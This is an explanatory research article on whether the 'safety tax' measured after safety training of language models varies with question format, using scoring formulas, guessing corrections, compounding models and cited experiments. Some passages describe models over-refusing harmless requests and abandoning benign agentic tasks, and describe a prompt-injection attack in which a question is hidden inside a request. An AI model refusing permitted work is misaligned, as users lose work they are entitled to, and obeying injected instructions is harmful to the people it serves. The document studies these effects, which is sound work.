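# Does the capability loss measured after safety training depend on question format?

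## What is compared before and after safety training

Developers train a language model in several rounds. One of the later rounds is safety training, which fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a comparatively small set of examples) to refuse harmful requests, resist instructions hidden in the documents it reads, or otherwise behave safely. Safety training sometimes makes a model worse at ordinary work such as mathematics or operating software. Researchers call this drop the safety tax, or the alignment tax when the training has broader aims. The size of the drop may depend on the format of the test: whether the model picks one of several options, writes its own answer, or uses tools to finish a task in several steps.

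### What safety training does to a model

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning on refusals. The developer pairs harmful questions with the replies the model should give, then trains the model to make those replies more likely. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Training made five passes over 1,000 harmful questions, each paired with a short fixed thought and a refusal. The share of harmful test questions that received a harmful answer fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, and average accuracy on three science and mathematics benchmarks fell from 63.4% to 32.5%.

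Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse. Training widens the gap between their probabilities, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model so that the new version does not drift too far from it. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) describes how an earlier method, SecAlign, uses such pairs to defend against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page, e-mail or file the model will read. For example, the method takes an ordinary request for the recipe for a named dish and inserts an unrelated question about the origins of yoga next to the word "omelette". The preferred response gives the recipe, and the rejected one talks about yoga. The pair contains no harmful content and no refusals, and it teaches the model which text counts as an instruction.

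Commercial developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and a grader rewards the good ones. xAI's model card for Grok 4.20 (2026) describes fine-tuning on responses that reason about the company's refusal policy, followed by reinforcement learning on a mix of harmful and benign requests. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, used reinforcement learning to teach OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini whose instructions to follow when instructions conflict. They warn that models can learn over-refusal (declining harmless requests) as a shortcut. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved to what it calls safe completions, which give the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits, and kept outright refusals for requests the model cannot safely fulfil. All of these methods count as safety training, but a capability loss that follows from training on refusals need not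 follow from training on helpful answers.

Developers measure ordinary ability alongside safety because a useless model can still score well on safety. For example, a model that returns nothing never obeys an attacker. Chen and colleagues saw something close to this when they tested SecAlign on Llama-3.3-70B. No injected attack succeeded on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools to carry out a user's requests, but the share of harmless tasks the model completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%.

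Testing the same model before and after safety training holds its size, design and earlier training constant. Outsiders can seldom make this comparison for commercial systems. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) surveyed what companies publish and found that they rarely report results from both before and after applying safety measures. Much of the evidence therefore comes from researchers who safety-train openly released models themselves.

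### The safety tax as a number

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the tax formally. Write θ₀ for the model's parameters before safety training and θ for its parameters afterwards. Draw a harmless prompt x, such as a problem in mathematics, coding or logic, let the model write a response y, and let an evaluator R(x, y) score that response for correctness or quality. Performance is the expected score over the prompts and over the responses the model might give:

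J(θ) = E[R(x, y)]

The change that safety training brings about is J(θ) − J(θ₀), and the safety tax is the size of that change when it is a loss:

T = max(J(θ₀) − J(θ), 0)

If a model's score falls from 80% to 74% after safety training, the tax is 6 points. If the score stays at 80% or rises to 83%, the tax is zero.

That cut-off at zero suits Sun and colleagues, who want to eliminate losses, but it makes formats harder to compare because it hides the difference between a gain and no change. It also makes the average tax positive even when the true change is zero, because about half of repeated measurements will show a small loss by chance and the rest will be recorded as zero. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) avoids both problems by defining the tax as the score before safety training minus the score after, with no cut-off, so an improvement counts as a negative tax. A comparison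 between formats needs this signed version.

Other authors define "safety tax" differently. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a sacrifice of general performance that fine-tuning on safety data "inevitably" brings. This definition assumes a loss whose existence should be tested. Guo and colleagues, for example, report "minimal capability regression" from their training. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) use the term in *The Alignment Veto* for the extra refusals a model produces on sensitive questions compared with benign ones. These refusals can lower a test score, but they are not themselves a drop in performance on ordinary tasks.

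### One drug dose in three formats

The formal definition doesn't specify what the prompts look like or how the evaluator scores a response. The test format determines both, and a single piece of content can illustrate how much changes with the format.

In *MedAgentBench*, Jiang, Black and colleagues (2025) built a simulated hospital record system. Two physicians wrote 300 tasks for a model to carry out in it. In one kind of task, the model must check a patient's latest potassium level and, if it is low, order a replacement dose. The correct dose is 10 milliequivalents (mEq) of oral potassium for every 0.1 mEq per litre below 3.5. If the level is 3.1, the shortfall is 0.4, so the model should order 40 mEq.

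The multiple-choice version of the prompt would state the potassium level and the dosing rule, then offer four options, perhaps 4, 20, 40 and 400 mEq. A model can answer correctly by calculating the dose, by ruling out 400 as far too high and choosing among the rest, or by luck.

For the free-response version, the examiner deletes the options and the model writes the dose. Scoring then takes some judgement, since "40 mEq", "forty milliequivalents" and "four 10-mEq tablets" are all correct. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) describes a common solution, in which a second language model receives the reference answer and decides whether the response matches it.

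Jiang and colleagues set the task in its agentic form. The prompt identifies the patient and gives the rule, but not the potassium level. The model has to search the laboratory results under the right code, read off the latest value, work out the dose and submit an order for the right drug. In each of at most eight rounds, it may request data, submit something to the record system or finish. Hand-written rules check the order. An invalid action or running out of rounds counts as failure. A model that correctly calculates 40 mEq but attaches the order to the wrong drug code scores zero, as does a model that cannot subtract 3.1 from 3.5.

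All three versions contain the same subtraction, but the multiple-choice options allow guessing and the agentic task lets errors compound over several steps. It is an open question whether the three versions measure the same ability, a property psychometricians call construct equivalence.

### Two ways to score a chosen letter

In a multiple-choice test, an examiner can find out which option a model prefers without letting it answer. In forced-choice scoring, the examiner compares the probabilities that the model assigns to each option letter as the first token of its reply, and records the most probable letter as the answer. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) first adds together the scores of equivalent tokens such as "a" and "A". Because the model generates no text, the method is fast but cannot register a refusal. It always records a letter, even if the model would have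 written that it cannot help with medical questions. Strictly speaking, forced-choice scoring also departs from the definition of Sun and colleagues, in which the evaluator scores a response that the model has produced.

The alternative is to let the model write its answer and then find the chosen letter in the text. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran both methods on finished chat models, without comparing them before and after safety training. For Llama2-7b-Chat, the two methods disagreed on 51.4% of the questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The model's accuracy was 41.0% when it wrote its answers and 34.9% under forced-choice scoring. Forced-choice scoring gave the better result on the exam's "moral scenarios" questions. The model refused all of them when it wrote its answers, and so failed the subject completely, while forced-choice scoring still recorded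 choices. Llama 2 is an old model, but evaluators still use both methods.

Extracting the answer letter from a reply can also introduce errors. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) describes a typical rule, which takes the first character of the reply as the answer if it is a valid option letter and otherwise searches the text backwards for a letter standing alone. Taken literally, this rule would count a refusal that opens with "As an AI" as option A and, on a ten-option test, "I cannot help" as option I. Safety training makes such openings more common, so a rule that had little effect on the score before training could distort it afterwards.

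### The difference between two differences

Let J(f, θ) be the expected score of the model with parameters θ when the test uses format f. The change in that format is

D(f) = J(f, θ) − J(f, θ₀),

the score after safety training minus the score before. The question is whether D differs between formats when the content stays the same. The difference, for instance D(agentic) − D(multiple-choice), is the format-by-training interaction. Estimating it takes at least four scores, from two versions of the model in two formats.

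A score gap between formats is easily mistaken for an interaction, which is a difference in how much the scores change. Suppose a model scores 80% on multiple choice and 60% on free response before safety training, and 75% and 55% afterwards. The formats differ by 20 points both times, but the change in score, D, is −5 points in both formats, so the interaction is zero. If the free-response score had fallen to 45% instead, D would be −5 points for multiple choice and −15 for free response, an interaction of 10 points.

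Format effects are common in finished models. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) asked six models the same news questions as multiple choice and as free response, and found that accuracy was lower in free response, by about 11% for Gemini 3 Pro and about 22% for GPT-4o-mini. In *ClinEdge* (2026), seven systems judged six clinical cases in both formats, and 16 of the 42 pass-or-fail verdicts changed with the format, 10 in favour of free response and 6 in favour of multiple choice. If the gap varies this much between models, it could well vary between two versions of one model. Neither study tested this, because neither included models from before safety training.

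Studies of safety training usually test a model before and after training, but with different content in each format. After SecAlign training, the Llama model of Chen and colleagues lost 0.5 points on MMLU and 53.6 on AgentDojo. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned a smaller reasoning model on refusals. It lost 14.1 points on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, and 71.2 on MATH500, where the model writes out answers to mathematics problems. Format may account for much of these differences or hardly any, because exam questions and office tasks also differ in subject and difficulty. Scores in the agentic format do not always fall further. Meta-SecAlign, the improved training method of Chen and colleagues, lowered the same Llama model's MMLU score by 0.4 points and raised its AgentDojo score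 by 24.7, though the gain did not recur in the other models they tested.

Fine-tuning unrelated to safety provides a cleaner example. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) first reported that fine-tuned models scored 3.0 points lower than their base model on commonsense questions. When the models answered the same 300 questions with a single letter, without reasoning at length first, the fine-tuned models scored 1.7 points higher than the base model. This 4.7-point interaction between fine-tuning and answer format led to the withdrawal of the original claim.

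Four mechanisms could make the measured effect of safety training depend on question format, and more than one may operate in the same model. Safety training may damage the ability itself, as Huang and colleagues concluded from the falling scores of their reasoning models, with the damage showing up more in some formats than in others. The ability may survive while the model withholds its answers. Zahraei and colleagues found that when a safety-trained model refuses a sensitive survey question, the probabilities it gives the options often match human responses better than the answers it gives freely. Some failures may arise only in multi-step tasks. In *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), models trained to resist injected instructions failed at the first step of 47–77% of harmless agentic tasks, compared with 3% for models without that training. Finally, the scoring may create the difference. In *The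 Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) scored the same outputs of a preference-trained model (again not safety training) at 61.6% under exact matching and at 98.8% once "Item 1" and "1" counted as the same answer.

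## How one loss of ability yields three different score drops

If safety training lowers a model's chance of working out an answer from 80% to 70% and changes nothing else, its scores will drop by different amounts on multiple-choice, free-response and agentic tests, because each format converts ability into a score by a different rule. The format-by-training interaction will therefore not be zero, even though the loss of ability is the same. Unequal drops alone are not evidence that safety training does more damage in one format than in another.

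### Guessing hides part of the loss

In free response, if the marking is accurate, the score is simply p, the chance that the model knows the answer. In multiple choice, a model that doesn't know can guess. If it guesses blindly among k options, its expected accuracy is

p + (1 − p)/k

With four options, a model with p = 0.80 scores 0.80 + 0.20/4 = 0.85, and a model with p = 0.70 scores 0.70 + 0.30/4 = 0.775. The score drops 10 points on free response but 7.5 on multiple choice, because the model guesses correctly on a quarter of the questions it can no longer answer. The drop would be only 5 points on a true-or-false test and 9 on a ten-option test.

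Examiners of human test takers have long used a correction for this. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives it as

R − W/(C − 1)

where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and C the number of options. On 100 four-option questions, the model would average 85 right and 15 wrong before training, for a corrected score of 85 − 15/3 = 80. Afterwards it would average 77.5 right and 22.5 wrong, for a corrected score of 70. The correction recovers the 10-point loss exactly, but it adds no information. When the model answers every question, the corrected scores are just the raw scores on a stretched scale, with every difference multiplied by C/(C − 1). Unanswered questions count as neither right nor wrong, so an examiner who enters refusals as wrong answers deducts an extra third of a point for each one.

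The correction works only if test takers guess blindly, but they often know enough to rule out an option. Frary describes someone who knows none of the answers to 15 four-option questions but can eliminate one wrong option on each. Guessing among the remaining three gives 5 right and 10 wrong on average, for a corrected score of 1⅔ instead of the intended zero. Frary therefore warns against reading a corrected score as the score on a comparable fill-in-the-blank test. Language models also gain from elimination, some more than others. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) puts the gain on one reading test at 0.03 for the strongest model and 0.24 for the weakest.

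A multiple-choice test with the standard correction could show a smaller or a larger safety tax than free response, depending on whether the model keeps its ability to rule out wrong options. Suppose the model can rule out two of the four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, both before and after safety training. Its raw score falls from 90% to 85%, and its corrected score from 86.7% to 80%, a loss of 6.7 points, compared with 10 on free response. If safety training also destroys the model's ability to rule options out, the raw score falls from 90% to 77.5%, and the corrected score from 86.7% to 70%, a loss of 16.7 points.

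### Compounding usually enlarges it

An agentic task requires several such answers in a row. If all n steps must succeed and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of completing the task is pⁿ. For five steps, a fall in p from 0.80 to 0.70 lowers the success rate from 0.33 to 0.17. The agentic score drops 16 points, compared with 10 in free response and 7.5 in multiple choice.

The effect is more striking when each step is nearly certain. A fall from 0.99 to 0.98 per step is a single point in free response, and most benchmarks could not tell it from noise. Over twenty steps it takes the success rate from 0.82 to 0.67. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the number of steps a model can complete before its success rate drops to a chosen level s:

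H = ln(s)/ln(p)

When s is one half, lowering the per-step accuracy p from 0.99 to 0.98 roughly halves H, the length of task the model can manage, from about 69 steps to about 34.

The number of steps in a task is often hard to count. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) instead assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human. Doubling the length of a task then squares the success rate, so an agent that finishes half of all one-hour tasks finishes a quarter of the two-hour ones. This model fitted data from METR, an organisation that times people and AI agents on the same tasks, roughly as well as METR's own curve.

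### Clustered errors and second chances

These formulas hold only if steps fail independently and no failed step can be corrected. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long agentic tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

Errors may cluster in certain tasks. In the extreme case, a model gets either every step of a task right or none. A model that gets 80% of steps right completes 80% of tasks, and if its step accuracy falls to 70%, its task score falls by 10 points, the same as in free response. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so it is hard to see how much errors cluster. Ord has since concluded that the failure rate declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves cannot establish this. Even if every task has a constant failure rate, the pooled rate will seem to decline,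 because the long tasks that agents still complete are mostly the easy ones.

Zhao's remedy is to run each task more than once. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of all runs. If it has a 50% chance of success on every task, two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If it always completes half of the tasks and never completes the others, both runs will succeed 50% of the time. When Zhao applied this idea to METR's repeated runs, failure rates appeared to rise within a task for five frontier models in an earlier release of the data. The result for a later release depended on how METR had obtained its human times, so it is still unclear whether failure rates rise or fall within a task.

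One error can also cause another. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and had them keep a running total over many turns. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, later accuracy fell, except in models that reason at length before answering. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit, though harder tasks may explain part of that gap. Neither result involves safety training. If safety training did add a few early errors, a model whose errors cause further errors would lose more accuracy than pⁿ predicts.

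Retries can shrink or enlarge the drop. Suppose an agent notices each failed step and can retry it once, with the same probability of success, p. Each step then succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)². Over twenty steps, lowering p from 0.99 to 0.98 reduces the success rate by 0.6 points, compared with 15 without retries. Over five steps, lowering p from 0.80 to 0.70 reduces the success rate from 0.815 to 0.624. This 19-point loss is larger than the 16-point loss without retries because the second attempts get worse along with the first.

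Safety training could also damage only a model's ability to recover from errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues use a simple model to show how much recovery matters. At each step, an agent on the right track has a 3% chance of making an error, and an agent that has made an error has a 5% chance of failing for good and some chance r of getting back on track. After 100 steps, about 10% of agents have avoided failure if r is zero, and about 60% if r is 25%. Training that lowered r, perhaps by making the model give up at the first obstacle, would severely cut agentic scores and leave scores on single questions unchanged.

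### A refusal costs more when a task has more calls

A similar calculation applies when the model keeps its ability but sometimes refuses. Suppose safety training gives the model a 5% chance of refusing any given request. Forced-choice scoring shows no loss, because it cannot record a refusal. Free response loses 5% of its correct answers, so a score of 80% falls to 76%. If the model writes out its multiple-choice answers and the examiner marks refusals as wrong, 85% falls to 80.75%. This drop is slightly larger because the model also loses some lucky guesses.

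If the model refuses 5% of steps and a ten-step task ends at the first refusal, the model gets through all ten steps without refusing only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time, so it loses about 40% of the tasks it would have completed. This figure also assumes that refusals are independent. If they depend on the subject of the task, so that the model refuses 5% of tasks outright and never refuses the others, the loss is 5%. If refusals are random and the software retries each refused step once, a step fails only when the model refuses twice, and the loss over ten steps is about 2.5%.

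### Floors and ceilings

Compounding magnifies a small loss only if the model's success rate per step, p, is high enough, which for five independent steps means above about 0.67. Below that, the agentic score drops by less than p does. For example, if p falls from 0.40 to 0.30, the five-step success rate falls from 1.0% to 0.2%. The free-response score drops 10 points, while the agentic score drops only 0.8 because it was already near zero.

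An easy test can also hide a loss, because the model can lose some ability and still answer nearly every question correctly. Psychometricians usually treat ability as having no upper limit and relate it to the chance of success, p, through the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, a 73% chance has log-odds of 1, and a 98% chance has log-odds of 4. Suppose safety training lowers ability by one unit on this scale. Accuracy on an easy question might fall from 98.2% to 95.3%, a loss of 3 points. The same change in ability would lower accuracy on a harder question from 62% to 38%, a loss of 24 points. Removing the answer options often makes a question harder. If that moves accuracy from near the ceiling to the middle of the range, the free-response score will drop much more than the multiple-choice score, even if the model never guesses.

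*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), which did not involve safety training, provides a rare measurement of how much a ceiling on scores can contribute. On mathematics problems, the advantage of widely used languages over less used ones was smaller in larger models. A quarter of the combinations of model and language scored above 90%, so the gap might have narrowed only because the higher scores had little room to rise. The researchers repeated the analysis using only models that scored below 90% in English. The gap still shrank with model size, but they attributed a quarter to a third of the original effect to the ceiling. They had measured the effect in log-odds, so using that scale does not fully prevent ceilings from distorting results.

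### The ranking of formats depends on the scale

Researchers can express a drop in points, as a proportion of the starting score, or in log-odds. The table shows all three for the same 10-point loss per answer or step, from a high and a low starting point, assuming independent steps and no recovery.

| Chance per answer or step | Format | Score before and after | Points | Proportion | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
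| 0.80 to 0.70 | Multiple-choice, four options | 85.0% to 77.5% | −7.5 | −8.8% | −0.50 |
| 0.80 to 0.70 | Free-response | 80.0% to 70.0% | −10.0 | −12.5% | −0.54 |
| 0.80 to 0.70 | Agentic, five steps | 32.8% to 16.8% | −16.0 | −48.7% | −0.88 |
| 0.40 to 0.30 | Multiple-choice, four options | 55.0% to 47.5% | −7.5 | −13.6% | −0.30 |
| 0.40 to 0.30 | Free-response | 40.0% to 30.0% | −10.0 | −25.0% | −0.44 |
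| 0.40 to 0.30 | Agentic, five steps | 1.0% to 0.2% | −0.8 | −76.3% | −1.45 |

The agentic test has the largest drop on every scale when the starting point is high. When it is low, the agentic test has the smallest drop in points but the largest on the other two scales. The scale also affects how much the drops differ between tests. When the chance of success per step falls from 0.99 to 0.98, a twenty-step task loses fifteen times as many points as a single free-response question, but its log-odds fall by 0.80, compared with 0.70 for the question.

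Even a finding of no interaction depends on the scale. In the earlier example, multiple choice fell from 80% to 75% and free response from 60% to 55%, so the interaction in points was zero. But free response lost more as a proportion of its starting score (8.3% against 6.3%), while multiple choice lost more in log-odds (0.29 against 0.20). *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a guide for medical researchers, states the general rule that when two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both. Format and safety training usually both affect scores, so a researcher who tries enough scales will find an interaction.

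The proportional drop also depends on whether the researcher has subtracted chance. The multiple-choice drop of 8.8% in the table becomes 12.5% after the correction for guessing, the same as in free response. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) measured how consistently tool-using agents act when the language of a request changes. Subtracting chance agreement left the spread between models at 3.0 points but raised it from 4.1% to 18.8% in relative terms, because the scores shrank about fivefold. Guessing can also distort results on a log-odds scale. In school numeracy tests, *Controlling Bias in Both Constructed Response and Multiple-Choice Items* (2018) found that guessing on multiple-choice items distorted the estimated difficulty of free-response items too, once analysts had placed both on the same scale.

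The right scale depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company deciding whether to deploy a safety-trained model should measure the drop in percentage points, because it needs to know how many more tasks will fail. A researcher who suspects random refusals should look at proportions, since such refusals remove a fixed share of correct answers whatever the starting score. Log-odds are suitable if training is assumed to shift a single underlying ability, provided that guessing and multiple steps have not distorted the scale.

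### What an interaction must exceed

Psychologists met this problem in experiments on memory. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) notes that the share of items people recall need not rise linearly with the amount stored in memory. A difference in how fast two groups forget may therefore vanish or reverse when the researcher measures storage instead of recall. The only interactions that remain under every such rescaling are crossovers, in which the order of the conditions changes. Crossovers are uncommon. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) examined 66 significant interactions from one year of a psychology journal and classed only 4 as safe from rescaling.

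Test formats need a stricter rule because each format has its own function connecting ability to score, whereas Loftus assumed that one function connects memory to recall in every condition. The curves for different formats can cross. In the example with retries, the agentic score starts above the free-response score (82% against 80%) and ends below it (62% against 70%), although both drops come from the same loss. But if higher ability always means a higher score, a single loss of ability cannot raise the score in one format and lower it in another. The fine-tuned models that lost 3.0 points with long reasoning and gained 1.7 with single-letter answers show this pattern, if both changes are larger than chance variation. A flat score in one format and a fall in another is weaker evidence against a single loss, because, as Wagenmakers and colleagues warn, a test near its floor or ceiling can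 easily miss a small change.

When scores fall in every format, the researcher has to compare the observed drop with a predicted one. Free-response scores on the individual steps give p before and after safety training, and the formulas then predict a range for the drop in each of the other formats. For a fall in p from 0.80 to 0.70 over five steps, the agentic score should drop 10 points if errors cluster completely, 16 if they are independent and 19 if the agent can retry each step once. An agentic drop of 18 points would therefore need no special explanation, even though it is 8 points larger than the free-response drop. A drop of 30 points would need an explanation if repeated runs showed that the excess was not noise.

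Some reported differences are too large for this arithmetic to explain. SecAlign training lowered a Llama model's score by 0.5 points on MMLU and 53.6 points on AgentDojo. Corrected for guessing among four options, the MMLU loss is about 0.7 points. If each step of an AgentDojo task suffered the same loss and steps failed independently, a task would need more than 300 steps to produce the AgentDojo drop, far more than an ordinary office request takes. Either the two benchmarks depend on different abilities, or something other than a uniform loss contributed to the AgentDojo drop. For instance, a 20% chance of abandoning the task at each of ten tool calls would lower the AgentDojo score from its original 59.8% to 6.4% with no loss of ability.

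## The view that safety training lowers ability in every format

The simplest explanation for a lower score after safety training is that the model has become worse at the task. A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and it uses the same weights whether it answers a multiple-choice question, writes out a calculation or operates software. If fine-tuning on refusals damages the weights the model uses for arithmetic, changing the question format will not restore the ability, and formats will differ only in how much of the loss they detect.

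Good evidence supports this view. Safety training lowers scores on mathematics problems that contain nothing to refuse, and more of it can lower them further. When Xie and colleagues raised the number of refusals in a reasoning model's training set from 100 to 600, the model's accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that moving the weights partway back towards their old values restores some of the performance lost to a broader kind of alignment training.

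### Forgetting, interference and shorter reasoning

One proposed mechanism is forgetting. Training on a new task does not reward a network for keeping its old skills, so the weights behind those skills can drift. Lin and colleagues compared several remedies. The most effective was to average the weights from before training, θ₀, with those from after it, θ:

(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ

where α lies between 0 and 1. Averaging gave a better trade-off between old skills and new behaviour than nearly every alternative, including penalties for moving the weights too far. It also gave up some of the new behaviour. The recovery is therefore weaker evidence of forgetting than it seems, because a partial return to the old weights would also undo any new habit of answering badly or briefly.

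A second mechanism is interference between objectives. At each training step, the weights move in the direction that most improves the safety objective, and that direction may be a bad one for reasoning. Sun and colleagues write g_s and g_r for the gradients of the safety and reasoning losses and η for the step size. To a first approximation, one safety step changes reasoning performance by

η⟨g_s, g_r⟩

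The bracket is positive if the two gradients point in similar directions and negative if they conflict. The SAVeR² method removes from each safety step the part that opposes reasoning. Interference had a small effect in this experiment. Without the correction, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 2.5 points lower on MATH500 and 1.2 points lower on a coding benchmark. Without reasoning problems in the training mix, it scored 2.5 and 3.6 points lower on the same benchmarks.

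The third mechanism is shorter reasoning. In DirectRefusal, the refusal dataset of Huang and colleagues, the fixed thought is the single sentence "I should not answer this question!" A model that learns to stop reasoning after one sentence will do badly on hard mathematics even if it can still do every step. Unlike forgetting, this mechanism would lower scores only in formats that allow reasoning. Forced-choice scoring leaves no room for reasoning before or after training, so a model that had only learned to reason more briefly should keep its score.

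### Three benchmarks and two datasets

Huang and colleagues ran their main experiment on s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had built by fine-tuning the ordinary chat model Qwen-32B-instruct on worked solutions. They trained one copy on DirectRefusal and another on 1,000 examples from SafeChain, in which each refusal follows a long chain of thought that a larger DeepSeek model wrote for that question. DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers. SafeChain only halved their share, to 30.8%, but it reduced accuracy far less.

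| Benchmark | Format | Before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | Free-response | 40.0% | 13.3% | 30.0% |
| MATH500 | Free-response | 91.6% | 48.8% | 87.4% |
| GPQA | Multiple-choice, four options | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% |
| GPQA, corrected for guessing | Multiple-choice, four options | 44.8% | 13.8% | 35.4% |

After DirectRefusal, the raw GPQA score fell by 23.2 points, less than AIME24 (26.7) or MATH500 (42.8). Correcting for chance raises the GPQA loss to 31.0 points, between the losses on the two written tests. After SafeChain, the corrected GPQA loss (9.4) was again between those on AIME24 (10.0) and MATH500 (4.2), but AIME24 had the largest loss. As a share of the starting score, the DirectRefusal losses were 69% on GPQA, 67% on AIME24 and 47% on MATH500. These figures give no evidence that either format loses more. They are also imprecise, since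 AIME24 has only 30 problems and its drop from 40.0% to 13.3% after DirectRefusal is a difference of 8 correct answers, from 12 to 4.

The model trained on DirectRefusal scored lower on all three benchmarks than Qwen-32B-instruct, which never had the reasoning training. On MATH500 it scored 48.8%, against 65.2% for Qwen. If safety training had only stopped the model from reasoning at length, its scores should have been close to Qwen's. The further drop could come from damage to the underlying ability or from the model refusing mathematics problems, since benchmarks count refusals as wrong answers.

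Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, using only GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered their scores by 15.2 and 14.6 points, so the loss is not limited to s1.1, but a single benchmark cannot show whether the loss depends on format. After SafeChain training, LIMO32B lost 8.1 points on GPQA and became no safer, with its rate of harmful answers going from 29.5% to 30.5%. Fine-tuning on any unfamiliar text might also have lowered the score. Testing this would require a control model given non-safety fine-tuning.

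### The older finding that only small models lose

Earlier studies looked at reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards helpfulness as well as harmlessness. Lin and colleagues applied a simple version to OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model. The model wrote several replies to each prompt, a reward model chose the best, and the model trained on those. As the reward rose, scores fell steadily on French-to-English translation and on two reading comprehension tests with written answers. Accuracy on four sets of multiple-choice questions, which Lin and colleagues group as common sense, rose at first and then fell.

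A general loss of ability fits the later part of that run, when every score was falling, but not the early part, when one score rose while another fell. Content may explain that divergence as well as format does, since translating a sentence and choosing the sensible option draw on different knowledge. Scoring may also contribute, because the written tests are scored by overlap with a reference text, so a model that learns a chattier style can lose points without translating or reading any worse.

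Two Anthropic studies suggested that the capability loss depends on model size. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) tested models with and without a prompt that told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. On one evaluation, the prompt lowered the scores of small models but raised those of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. A prompt does not change the weights, so damage to them cannot explain this loss. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found the same pattern after RLHF. Averaged over seven tests without worked examples in the prompt, accuracy fell for small models and rose for the two largest.

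Format complicates this result too. Large models improved on every test except TriviaQA, where the model writes its answer. Bai and colleagues noticed that listing the options in the prompt, as they did for multiple-choice questions, tends to raise large models' scores and lower small models' scores. But format cannot explain the whole trend, because RLHF had the same effect on HumanEval, where the model writes a program: small models' scores fell and large models' scores rose.

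Few researchers have since measured how capability loss varies with model size. Canale (2026) reviewed the evidence in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* and still relied mainly on these two studies. Newer results do not support a simple rule about size. Huang and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model lost about half its average score, whereas the average score of Sun and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 45.9% to 47.4% over five benchmarks. Safety data and training method seem to matter more than size.

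### Safety data in the model's own words

DeepSeek32B, one of the models Huang and colleagues tested, lost only 1.0 point on GPQA after training on SafeChain. That model had learned to reason from DeepSeek's outputs, and a DeepSeek model had also generated the SafeChain examples. The researchers conjectured that training does less harm when the text resembles what the model would have written.

Xie and colleagues turned this idea into a method called distribution-grounded refinement. Before training, they ask the model to restate the reasoning and the refusal in each safety example in its own words. If a restatement is too long or comments on the task, they keep the original text. They tested the method on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model above. Its average accuracy on four benchmarks was 57.8% before safety training, 18.5% after ordinary training on DirectRefusal and 48.7% after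 training on the restated version. The loss in safety was small, with 96.3% of responses to harmful prompts judged safe instead of 99.5%.

Restating the data improved accuracy in both formats. GPQA accuracy was 39.9% before safety training, 25.8% after training on the original data, and 37.9% after training on the restated data. For MATH500, the figures were 81.4%, 10.2% and 65.6%. With a variant that trained only a small set of added weights, no benchmark fell by more than 0.6 points, and 98.7% of responses were safe. The method helped much less with another dataset, STAR-1, where it raised the average by 3.4 points.

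Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) use no outside answers in *ThinkSafe*. The model writes its own safety examples while a prompt steers it towards refusing, and a filter discards the unsafe ones. They prove that, of all the response distributions that would pass the filter, the model's own accepted responses are the closest to its original behaviour, measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions). Their models became much safer and kept competitive reasoning scores.

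These methods show that a model can learn to refuse without losing much ability. But each method trains a fresh copy instead of repairing a damaged one, so the results don't show whether the badly trained models still had the ability.

The evidence that distribution shift causes the loss is also weaker than it looks. Xie and colleagues found that accuracy fell as a model's MATH500 answers grew less similar to those it gave before safety training. They attribute the low word overlap to stock safety phrases that the models kept repeating, which implies that these phrases appeared in answers to mathematics problems. An answer that repeats safety phrases is both unlike the original and wrong, so similarity and accuracy would fall together whether or not the model had become worse at mathematics.

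### Reports of no loss, and of a gain

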